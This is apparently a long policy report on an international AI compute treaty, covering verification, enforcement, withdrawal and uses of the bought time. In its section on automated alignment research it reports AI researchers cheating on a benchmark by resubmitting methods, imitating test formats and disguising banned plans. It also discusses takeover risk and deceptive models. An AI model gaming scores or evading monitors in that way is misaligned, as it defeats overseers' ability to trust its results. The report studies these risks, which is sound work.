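Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have an equivalent for AI. The ratings combine technical difficulty with how much cooperation a tool would need, who would want it and how soon it could start. The paper discusses one example at each level:

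- A database of public information rates high. The IAEA's version collects news, research papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts correct the labels that software has given them. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
- Voluntary reporting rates medium. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, or report more often. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, but they would have to choose to say more.
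- Complete inventories of equipment rate low. They would require a central body with the power to demand them and the ability to keep them confidential, and no such body exists.

Krawec's rating reflects how easily a tool could be introduced, not how much it would prove. A database of public information would probably miss a state's secret chips, and a compute treaty could hardly begin without an inventory of chips. The results therefore suggest that the IAEA tools that are easiest to adopt would help prepare for a regime but would not form its core.

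Krawec also describes how the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from elsewhere. This practice is worth copying because a false declaration has to agree with all of these sources. But the agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year. For material that a state could quickly turn into a bomb, it aims to detect a diversion within a month. A state with a million connected chips could finish two large training runs in that month.

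### Enforcement and withdrawal

A compute treaty would be hard to enforce through slow collective decisions. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions on North Korea five days after the 2006 bomb test, but almost four years after the country had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Iran deal had a faster mechanism. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but 30 days is still twice as long as the two-week breakout.

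The parties could agree on automatic responses to violations. If a state expelled inspectors, for example, neutral hosts would cut off its access to chips abroad, and the other members would stop shipping it chips and chip-making machines and be free to exceed the limits themselves. Only the loss of access to chips abroad would reduce the computing power available for the violator's initial run. The embargo would mainly affect what it could do later.

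An embargo also works only on a country that needs foreign chips. Bessent says China is ordering few of the H200s it is allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply, and he believes it is many years behind. If he is right, a threat to cut off chips would still matter for some time, though each new Chinese chip factory would weaken it. No penalty short of sabotage or military attack is likely to be both quick and severe against a state with its own chips and factories.

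A treaty needs separate rules for open withdrawal, because a state that leaves lawfully has not cheated. Three months' notice, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is useful only if the limits still apply and inspectors stay until the last day. Otherwise the state could finish its breakout before the notice expires. The treaty could also require a departing state to keep its chips in storage until then, and specify that a suspended notice must start again in full, which would close the loophole North Korea claimed.

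### When the evidence is ambiguous

Most alarms may be false even if the inspectors are good. Suppose a party cheats in one year out of twenty, and inspections raise an alarm in 90% of the years when it cheats and 10% of the years when it does not. In a thousand years there would be 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third would be real. If a second, independent check of the same quality also raised an alarm, the probability of cheating would rise to about 81%.

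A short breakout leaves little time for a second check. If the accused party could finish a dangerous model in two weeks, the other side would be tempted to act on the first alarm, even though that alarm would probably be false. Slowing breakout therefore makes the treaty safer for honest parties as well as harder to break. Until breakout is slow, the parties could make the first response small and automatic. The suspect site would shut down for a few days while engineers from both sides looked for a fault, and its owner would get compensation if they cleared it. This only works for sites that inspectors can reach. For a suspected hidden site, the parties would need an inspection that the accused state could not veto.

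Governments may reject even good evidence. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and later searches confirmed this. The United States did not accept the finding and invaded two weeks later. The IAEA could at least publish its evidence, whereas a compute verifier might have only the results from sealed machines that outsiders could not examine.

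### New leaders and reluctant companies

A regime that began in 2027 and lasted three years would outlast the current American administration, whose term ends in January 2029. The next president could leave it, as Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect. Trump had campaigned against the deal, and he left even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. From mid-2019 Iran openly exceeded those limits. A new president can also save an agreement, as Joe Biden did when he extended New START two days before it would have expired.

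A treaty approved by the US Senate would be politically harder to abandon than a deal made by the president alone, but approval needs 67 votes. Some politicians want much more than Trump has offered. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. KJZZ reported that voters from both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed unchecked data centre growth. Opposing a nearby data centre is not the same as supporting a treaty, though both would restrict the same industry.

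Companies would lobby governments both for and against joining. Chip makers want customers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more wary. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in a November essay for independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of AI development. Such support may weaken once a freeze costs a company money or protects a competitor's lead.

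American companies are already accepting some outside checks. On 3 December, those that had signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A future treaty could build on these audits. But the companies hire the auditors, who monitor the safety of models, so a foreign government would learn little from them about the number of chips or their use.

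China's central government might have trouble getting local officials to comply with a treaty. During its clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province could have similar reasons to help a large data centre evade the treaty. Beijing could then be in breach without intending to cheat, and might find it hard to prove to Washington that the breach was unintended.

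### Countries outside the deal

Two states could sign first, but they could not run the regime alone for long. Other countries host data centres, make the machines and memory that chip factories need, and could supply a party that wanted to break out. An outsider's build-up can also make an agreement less valuable to its members, as happened with the INF Treaty.

Washington is organising some of these countries for a different purpose. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The group could help enforce a compute treaty if it agreed to deny chips to violators. For now, Beijing is more likely to see it as part of the competition. The article's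 list of ten signatories does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a broader AI compact at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. His principles include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK describes this as letting independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks. That would not by itself involve counting chips or checking what the chips compute.

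The plan needs approval from the United States, China and the industry, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which retells a Politico report. One person familiar with the government's discussions described the approach as close to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could register chips and train inspectors in its own countries, giving larger powers a working system to join. It would have no right to enter American or Chinese data centres until those countries joined.

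## What should the bought time be used for?

A compute regime only delays dangerous AI, so its value depends on what people do during the delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying a delay would give society "more time to prepare" for superintelligence and to solve the problems it brings. Kokotajlo helped write Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents the plan, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, say one aim for that decade is to solve alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend.

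Other people would spend the time on vaccines, new laws, public debate or making humans more intelligent. These projects take very different amounts of time, and a three-year regime would allow enough time to finish only some of them.

### How much is a year of delay worth?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made the case for buying time in a 2026 essay. He argues that developers have to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before they build it, and that humanity could lose control of AI if they run out of time. AI systems may end up doing most of this safety research, but how long they have to do it still matters.

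In his example of the assurance game described earlier, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. The case for restraint depends on the 10% figure. If both countries slowed down but learned nothing, the risk would stay near 50% and restraint would gain them little.

Delay might also lead to deaths that safe superintelligence would have prevented. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both kinds of risk, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.85 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy for at least a few years.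 The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose analysis he builds on, counted only the interests of people alive today and found that a delay of more than a few years was rarely worthwhile.

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20%, and each year of work removes a third of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points, the sixth by 0.9 and the seventh by 0.6. Delay is worthwhile for six years by the 0.75% standard and for eleven by the 0.1% standard. But if the work removed only 2% of the remaining risk each year, even the first year would lower it by just 0.4 points, and people alive today would lose more from the delay than they gained.

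Carlsmith doubts that states could sustain a halt for decades, partly because they can't easily check each other's research on algorithms. He would therefore use the time for alignment research on real AI systems, and make developers show that each new level of capability is safe before they move to it. He disagrees with those who would abandon technical work and campaign only for a ban.

### Alignment research by people

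Human researchers would study how models represent goals, how to supervise work that people cannot easily check, and why training sometimes produces models that deceive. More money would pay for more researchers and chips, but it could not quickly give new researchers experience. The 28 safety researchers who took part in the Anthropic study described below had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. Someone who entered the field when a three-year regime began would reach that average six months before it ended.

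Experiments take time too. If each experiment takes five days and depends on the result of the last, a team can run at most 73 in a year, however many chips it has.

Researchers have not agreed on what would count as finishing this work. One reasonable test is whether they can predict from a model's training how it will behave in untested situations, and whether their predictions hold for the next, stronger model. Some supporters of a long halt think reaching this level of understanding could take decades. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too scarce and slow to solve the harder versions of the problem unless a regime gives them a very large amount of time.

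### Alignment research by AI systems

Carlsmith would prefer to use the time to have AI systems do much of the research. The parties would hold these systems at a capability level they judged they could control, and would run many copies. People could then learn how these systems fail before relying on their work, which is hard to do when a new model arrives every few months. The regime would have to allow enough inference for the research and give researchers access to sufficiently capable models.

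An August 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley shows what such systems can already do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, giving in to users who are wrong (sycophancy) and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, the process was as follows:

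1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The approved method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200.
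5. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and disqualified any method that had clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.
6. The AI researchers shared their code and scores, then tried again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

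A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The study combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the faults in almost all the simulated conversations that Petri, an auditing tool, used to provoke bad behaviour.

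For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero. Claude did no better starting from a human idea than choosing its own direction. Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI researcher costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people.

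The comparison was biased in Claude's favour, though. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In its summary, Anthropic says Claude closed 85% of the deception gap while six human researchers averaged 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people then refine what the systems find.

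Another experiment was closer to how a company might use AI researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but the normal procedure has to correct far more than ten faults.

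A monitor found that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In others it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a banned plan. None of this affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues say their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

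Anthropic also published the study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The evidence fits the narrower title better, because people already knew how to measure every fault in the study. The study also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why success may not carry over to work that is hard to check. Training rewards AI systems for output that reviewers accept, so the remaining errors tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. These errors may not resemble human mistakes, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand copies is weak evidence that they are right. Even correct findings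 could lead to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work on alignment with AI systems to converge on wrong answers. In remarks reprinted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in the attempt because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down development.

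The training runs are small enough that a compute regime could allow them. At 30 minutes each, all 1,601 attempts would take about 800 chip-hours, or roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow a single run eight times as large as that total without permission. The AI models doing the research are a harder problem, because a model that can improve another model's honesty can probably also improve its capabilities. Inspectors would therefore face the same difficulty as with any other limit on automated AI research.

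### Does safety research need stronger models?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research by depriving it of advanced models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and their theories achieved very little. She thought they had made great progress since, for instance when OpenAI and Anthropic used human feedback to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. She expected that during a pause this progress would stall, and plausible but false theories would become accepted because nobody could test them.

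Critics replied that training a model to be polite may teach it to play a nicer character without changing its goals, so the recent progress may be less impressive than it looks. They added that the failure of earlier theories does not show current methods will work. Others said they wanted a pause only until governments set up lasting rules, which would let developers continue once they had shown their systems were safe. Belrose doubted that enough countries would join even a temporary pause.

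A freeze would also leave researchers with the models they already had. In 2023 this would have meant GPT-4, but today it would mean systems that can run alignment experiments themselves. The Anthropic study partly supports Belrose, because it needed a strong model to do the research. But the experiments used small models, and the corrections still worked on larger ones.

Her objection is stronger the longer a regime lasts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults may be too new to have benchmarks, or too minor in weaker models to have been measured. Researchers with only today's models might never see such faults. Carlsmith's approach partly avoids this problem because each permitted step would give researchers a somewhat stronger model to study. Researchers would probably not run out of things to learn from existing models in two or three years, but they might during a complete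 freeze of ten years.

### Better evaluations and safety cases

AI researchers can only improve what someone has learned to measure. Anthropic concluded from an earlier automated study that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues propose software that would turn a few records of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. They also propose training a model to forecast the faults of the next generation of models by practicing on those of past generations.

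Developers would then use the results in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards. He thinks AI companies' safety cases should have to be at least as detailed as those in the nuclear and aviation industries.

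Testing for rare failures takes time. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tasks without one. If each task takes a day, 10,000 copies of the model would need 300 days. More chips would shorten the wait, but testers would still not know whether the tasks resembled real use or whether the model had detected that it was being tested. They learn this by seeing where their earlier tests went wrong.

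An international review body would take longer to build than the tests. Reviewers might need to see a developer's most valuable methods to judge a safety case. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed Chinese reviewers would leak, possibly to a secret programme that could then move faster. The work would be finished for a given class of systems when reviewers trusted by both sides could predict the failures that later testing found.

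### Defences against biological and cyber attack

Better defences would remain useful even if the regime collapsed. They would also make the delay safer, because existing AI systems will keep running during any slowdown, and Carlsmith warns that the danger of a biological catastrophe could rise as these systems give more people the relevant skills.

Much of the delay in building defences comes from manufacturing and installing them. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers that May because many owners had not installed it. In 2020 Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but producing enough for the world took much longer. Governments could use a slowdown to find and fix software flaws in hospitals and power grids,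 stockpile protective equipment and build spare vaccine factories.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* supports a large programme of this kind. It suggests further research on how to spend a defence budget of $100 trillion in the mid-2030s against biological, cyber and other threats, including manipulation by AI. That is close to the world's annual output today, but it assumes that AI will have made the world far richer by then. A shorter regime would need a much smaller plan.

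Defence is never finished because attackers adapt, so governments could instead set targets, such as fixing critical flaws within days or having enough protective equipment for every essential worker. A treaty would give governments more time to build this kind of resilience, though some people see resilience as an alternative to a treaty.

### Laws and guards against concentrated power

A slowdown would give legislatures time to write rules for AI and agencies time to hire people who can apply them. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Extra money could speed up drafting, but not the elections, negotiations and court cases that make a law durable.

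The AI Futures Project suggests that reforms could range from making it easier for the US government to hire technical experts to passing constitutional amendments. It expects industry to put enormous pressure on governments not to regulate, so a regulator would need protection from the companies it supervises.

Some of the new laws would have to guard against the regime itself. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate AI development in a single project, or in one country with enough military power to impose the rules on everyone else. Within a country, a regulator can approve a product without controlling it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, but no neutral body plays that role between the United States and China. As safeguards, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency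 and setting expiry dates for powers.

Belrose considered this danger decisive. In 2023 she put the chance of tyranny at about 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the existential risk from technical alignment failure at only 1–2%. Most supporters of a slowdown would put the alignment risk far higher. But anyone who thinks her estimate for tyranny is even partly right should want the safeguards in place before the regime gains much power. A good test is whether courts and legislatures can obtain the regime's records and overturn its decisions.

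### Public deliberation

Some supporters of a halt would stop development first and then decide how to use the time. They compare AI to a house fire, which people should put out before deciding whether to use the stove again. During a halt, the public could learn about the technology and help decide how fast it should develop, or whether some kinds of AI should exist at all.

Ireland's experience gives a rough idea of how long this takes. In October 2016 it convened a citizens' assembly that considered, among other things, whether to change the constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly made its recommendation in April 2017, and the country voted in May 2018. A government could pay for many such assemblies at once, but people would still need time to hear the evidence and argue about it. Reaching agreement between countries would take longer.

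The debate would also need some protection from persuasive AI systems. The AI Futures Project wants to limit their persuasive abilities but has not worked out how to distinguish an AI helping people learn from an AI convincing them that it is right.

Deliberation would be finished when a country had made a decision that even the losing side accepted as fair. Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that this choice won't really be available because no regime could prevent superintelligence forever. If he is right, the public could still decide how development should proceed and who should benefit.

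### Human cognitive enhancement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment is too hard even for today's most gifted researchers. They propose stopping AI development and using the time to make people more intelligent, so that those people could solve the problem.

Carlsmith thinks most forms of enhancement would take at least a decade. Scientists would have to make the technique work and apply it to people, who would then have to do the research. A child born in 2028 with enhanced intelligence would not turn 20 until 2048. Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but research and safety testing would still take years.

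Whole brain emulation, copying the workings of a human brain onto a computer, could make research faster once it existed, because emulated researchers could run quickly and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks scientists are quite far from an emulation that people could trust as much as the person it copied. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so more money could make a considerable difference. AI systems could also speed up the work, though biological experiments would still limit the pace. The regime would have to allow chips both for this research and for running the emulations.

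Enhancement would be finished only when the enhanced people had solved alignment, or at least shown they could make progress where others had failed. The enhanced people might also use their abilities to seek power, as people fear AI systems will. Carlsmith considers AI-assisted emulation a serious option for those who distrust automated alignment research, but thinks automated research is more promising.

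### Matching the work to the time available

The longer the parties expect a regime to last, the more they can invest in work that pays off late.

| Expected life | Work that could finish | Work worth starting | Poor bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Fixes for faults people can already measure; urgent software patches; incident-reporting rules | Building stockpiles; hiring regulators | Training new researchers; human enhancement |
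| One to three years | Tests and safety cases for existing systems; protective stockpiles; some national laws; a citizens' assembly | Harder alignment research, using AI systems; a review body that rivals trust | Enhancing people biologically |
| A decade or more | A new generation of alignment researchers; major government reforms; perhaps brain emulation, with help from AI | Research by enhanced people | Plans that need the halt to last for ever |

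*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) similarly matches the work to the time available. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranks his plans by how much political will they require. Several depend on a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over the remaining safety work.

| Plan | Who would act | Time for safety work | What they would do |
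|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and use it for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend its lead on a fast and possibly untidy handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none set aside | Use limited computing to get research out of AI systems and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe |
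| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to build political will |

Greenblatt personally estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Time does not explain the whole difference, because Plan A also assumes more money, more cooperation and more careful leaders. He recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. The scenario *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt also worked on, uses some of the same letters for different plans. According to thezvi, its Plan B is to sabotage rival projects to gain time, its Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and its Plan S is a complete shutdown.

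Only Plan A clearly needs a compute treaty, but its ten years are much longer than the three-year planning estimate for a regime's technical life. With the 1,000-fold shortfall used earlier, a limit would last ten years only if better methods cut the compute needed by no more than about half each year, and few published estimates of that rate are so low.

Governments that hope the regime will last ten years should therefore do the work of a three-year plan first. They could begin with tests, defences and AI-assisted research on existing models, and fund slower projects at the same time without depending on them. If the regime failed in its third year, they would still have useful results, while a programme that depended on enhanced humans would have almost none.

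### How the time could be wasted

A limit on training doesn't require anyone to do safety research. In the slowdown Dean and Larsen describe, a company could use all the chips freed from capabilities research to serve more customers and move its best researchers to new products. Some work that it called safety research might also make its models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models better behaved and much easier to sell.

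An agreement could reserve some of the chips for safety research. If a country with a million H100-equivalents set aside 5%, those 50,000 chips could match all the training in the Anthropic study in about a minute. That kind of research would therefore be limited less by chips than by the number of people who can design good tests and check the results. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when models work for days at a time, and studying those could take far more computing.

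Moving chips from capabilities research to safety would also slow development directly. The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow once AI systems improve AI, about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 3.5 and 8. But the reserved chips could be switched back to capabilities research, an overhang that Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls "dry tinder". At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's training cap in about 14 hours, so inspectors would have to watch the safety sites as closely as any others.

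Funding needs similar protection. If the parties paid several years of funding into a common fund when they signed, a new government could not cut it in the next budget. The fund could support universities and independent groups as well as AI companies, because the companies have an interest in finding their own products safe. It could require grant holders to publish their results unless publication would help someone build a forbidden system.

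The agreement could also set milestones. For a three-year regime, these might be:

- **After six months:** each side has reserved its chips, paid into the fund and published a list of the faults it will study.
- **After one year:** outside evaluators have tested the strongest existing models with tests their developers have never seen.
- **After two years:** developers have submitted safety cases for those models, and teams from both countries have tried to refute them.
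- **After three years:** researchers have predicted how a somewhat stronger model would behave, and reviewers have compared the predictions with the results of a single supervised training run.

Companies might aim for the milestones and neglect the underlying problems. When the AI researchers in the Anthropic study optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so evaluators should use several tests and keep some of them secret. The parties would also have to decide what happens when a company misses a milestone. If the limits then loosened automatically, a company that wanted to resume training would have a reason to fail. It would be safer to move that company's grants and reserved chips to another team, and to decide separately when the limits should end.

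## When should the time be taken, and how should the regime end?

A compute regime can delay dangerous AI for only a limited time, so its members have to decide whether to use that delay early or late. Some constraints on the length of the delay do not tighten while governments wait. Voters do not lose patience with restrictions before they begin, and a country with a two-year lead may still have it next year. But waiting shortens the time a compute limit would remain effective, because AI methods keep improving.

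In the earlier example, methods improved 10× a year and a hidden violator was short of compute by a factor of 1,000, so the limit failed after three years. If the regime started a year later, the violator would be short by a factor of only 100, and the limit would fail on the same date. If developers would otherwise reach the forbidden capability in two years, the regime delays it by one year with either starting date. Starting early gains more time only if the regime also slows research.

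| Regime starts | If research continues at its old pace | If the regime halves the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Fails in year 3, buys 1 year | Fails in year 6, buys 4 years |
| In one year | Fails in year 3, buys 1 year | Fails in year 5, buys 3 years |
| Just before year 2 | Fails in year 3, buys 1 year | Fails in year 4, buys 2 years |

So if limits on compute and research really do halve technical progress, each year of waiting costs a year of delay.

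### Stop now, or wait?

Nobody knows how close the danger is, and a limit imposed after it arrives is useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) worried that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had in mind a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. On his estimate, the danger could begin as early as March 2027.

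A pause is also easier to keep while AI is less capable. A state gains less by secretly building a slightly better chatbot than by building a system that could run its laboratories or its army. Today, the more powerful system would also take more hidden chips to build. The models still running on permitted chips would be less useful to a state that cheats.

The case for waiting is that a month of delay may be worth more later, when safety researchers have more advanced models to study and to work with. Scott Alexander set this out in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. He distinguished several kinds of pause:

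- **A simple pause** starts at once and lasts a set time, such as the six months that an open letter had requested that spring. Nobody in the debate defended it. Most people thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway.
- **A surgical pause** starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader can afford. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would pause for slightly less than two years.
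- **A regulatory pause** lasts until governments have set up an agency that can examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines.

Alexander also discussed a total stop, for people who expect advanced AI to fool any regulator.

The surgical pause makes the best use of each month, but it requires governments to know how close the danger is and how far ahead the leader is. If AI systems near the threshold made safety research four times as fast, a six-month pause at that point would yield as much safety research as two years today. Waiting would then yield more research on average unless the chance of missing the moment exceeded 75%. But missing the moment could also mean a catastrophe, so the acceptable chance is much lower. The same systems would probably speed up capabilities research too. If they made it four times as fast, a decision one month late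 would allow four months of progress at today's pace.

Amodei thinks extra time to study models would be useful now. He compares pausing to study the models of 2023 with learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking. The few alignment researchers Alexander had asked at the time disagreed, and said GPT-4 was keeping them busy. Amodei writes that today's models are a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

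Amodei does not show how he arrived at that figure, and the measures he has proposed so far may not deliver it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project.

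| Waiting period | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic will try voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. If the estimates are roughly right, even the longer waiting period would gain less than half of Amodei's first extra year.

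Lifland also thinks a year or two is too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it.

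The choice between early and late therefore depends largely on how much safety work remains. If a year of work remains, governments should save their restrictions for the most capable models they can still control. If ten years remain, they have already waited too long to be selective about timing. Waiting also carries a political risk. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against disruption from AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

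Governments may not get to choose when a pause begins. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, predict that an AI incident with a large death toll will push Trump to deal with Xi directly. Their example is a month-long power cut that kills two million people. If such an incident happened before better verification tools were ready, the pause would have to rely on the crude checks described earlier.

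### A full stop or a slower pace

A full pause and a longer slowdown can produce the same total delay. In the table, developers would normally reach a dangerous capability in two years, and governments want to delay it by another two. The last column shows what happens if the capability turns out to be only 18 months away.

| Schedule | Capability arrives | Time with models at least halfway there | Delay if it was really 18 months away |
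|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for two years, then normal pace | Year 4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Half the normal pace throughout | Year 4 | 2 years | 18 months |
| Normal pace, then stop for two years at the last moment | Year 4 | 3 years | None |

The late stop gives researchers the most time with advanced models, but it fails completely if governments misjudge the threshold by six months. Going at half pace keeps most of both advantages, and governments also wouldn't have to choose the right day to stop or restart. One proposal would spread as much progress as AI made in 2025 over five to ten years.

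Similarly, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that Plan A's supporters want to prohibit rapid, AI-driven acceleration so that progress continues at roughly its historical speed.

A full stop is simpler than a speed limit because inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training frontier models. Under a speed limit, they would have to measure progress, and governments would have to agree on how much to allow. Supporters of a stop also argue that the difficulty of knowing when it is safe to resume doesn't favor a slowdown, because a developer who moves slowly faces the same question before every step and learns the answer only by taking it. If researchers turned out to need stronger models, governments could end the stop and let development continue slowly.

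A stop would not deprive people of AI either. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone could still use the current ones. According to Rodriguez and Cox, even AI frozen at today's level would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

However, a limit on compute alone cannot stop AI progress completely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year. If methods also improve 3× a year, combined growth is 12×. Freezing the size of training runs would leave the 3× from methods, which is 44% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve 10× a year, it would leave 62%. A complete stop would also require restricting research, which is difficult.

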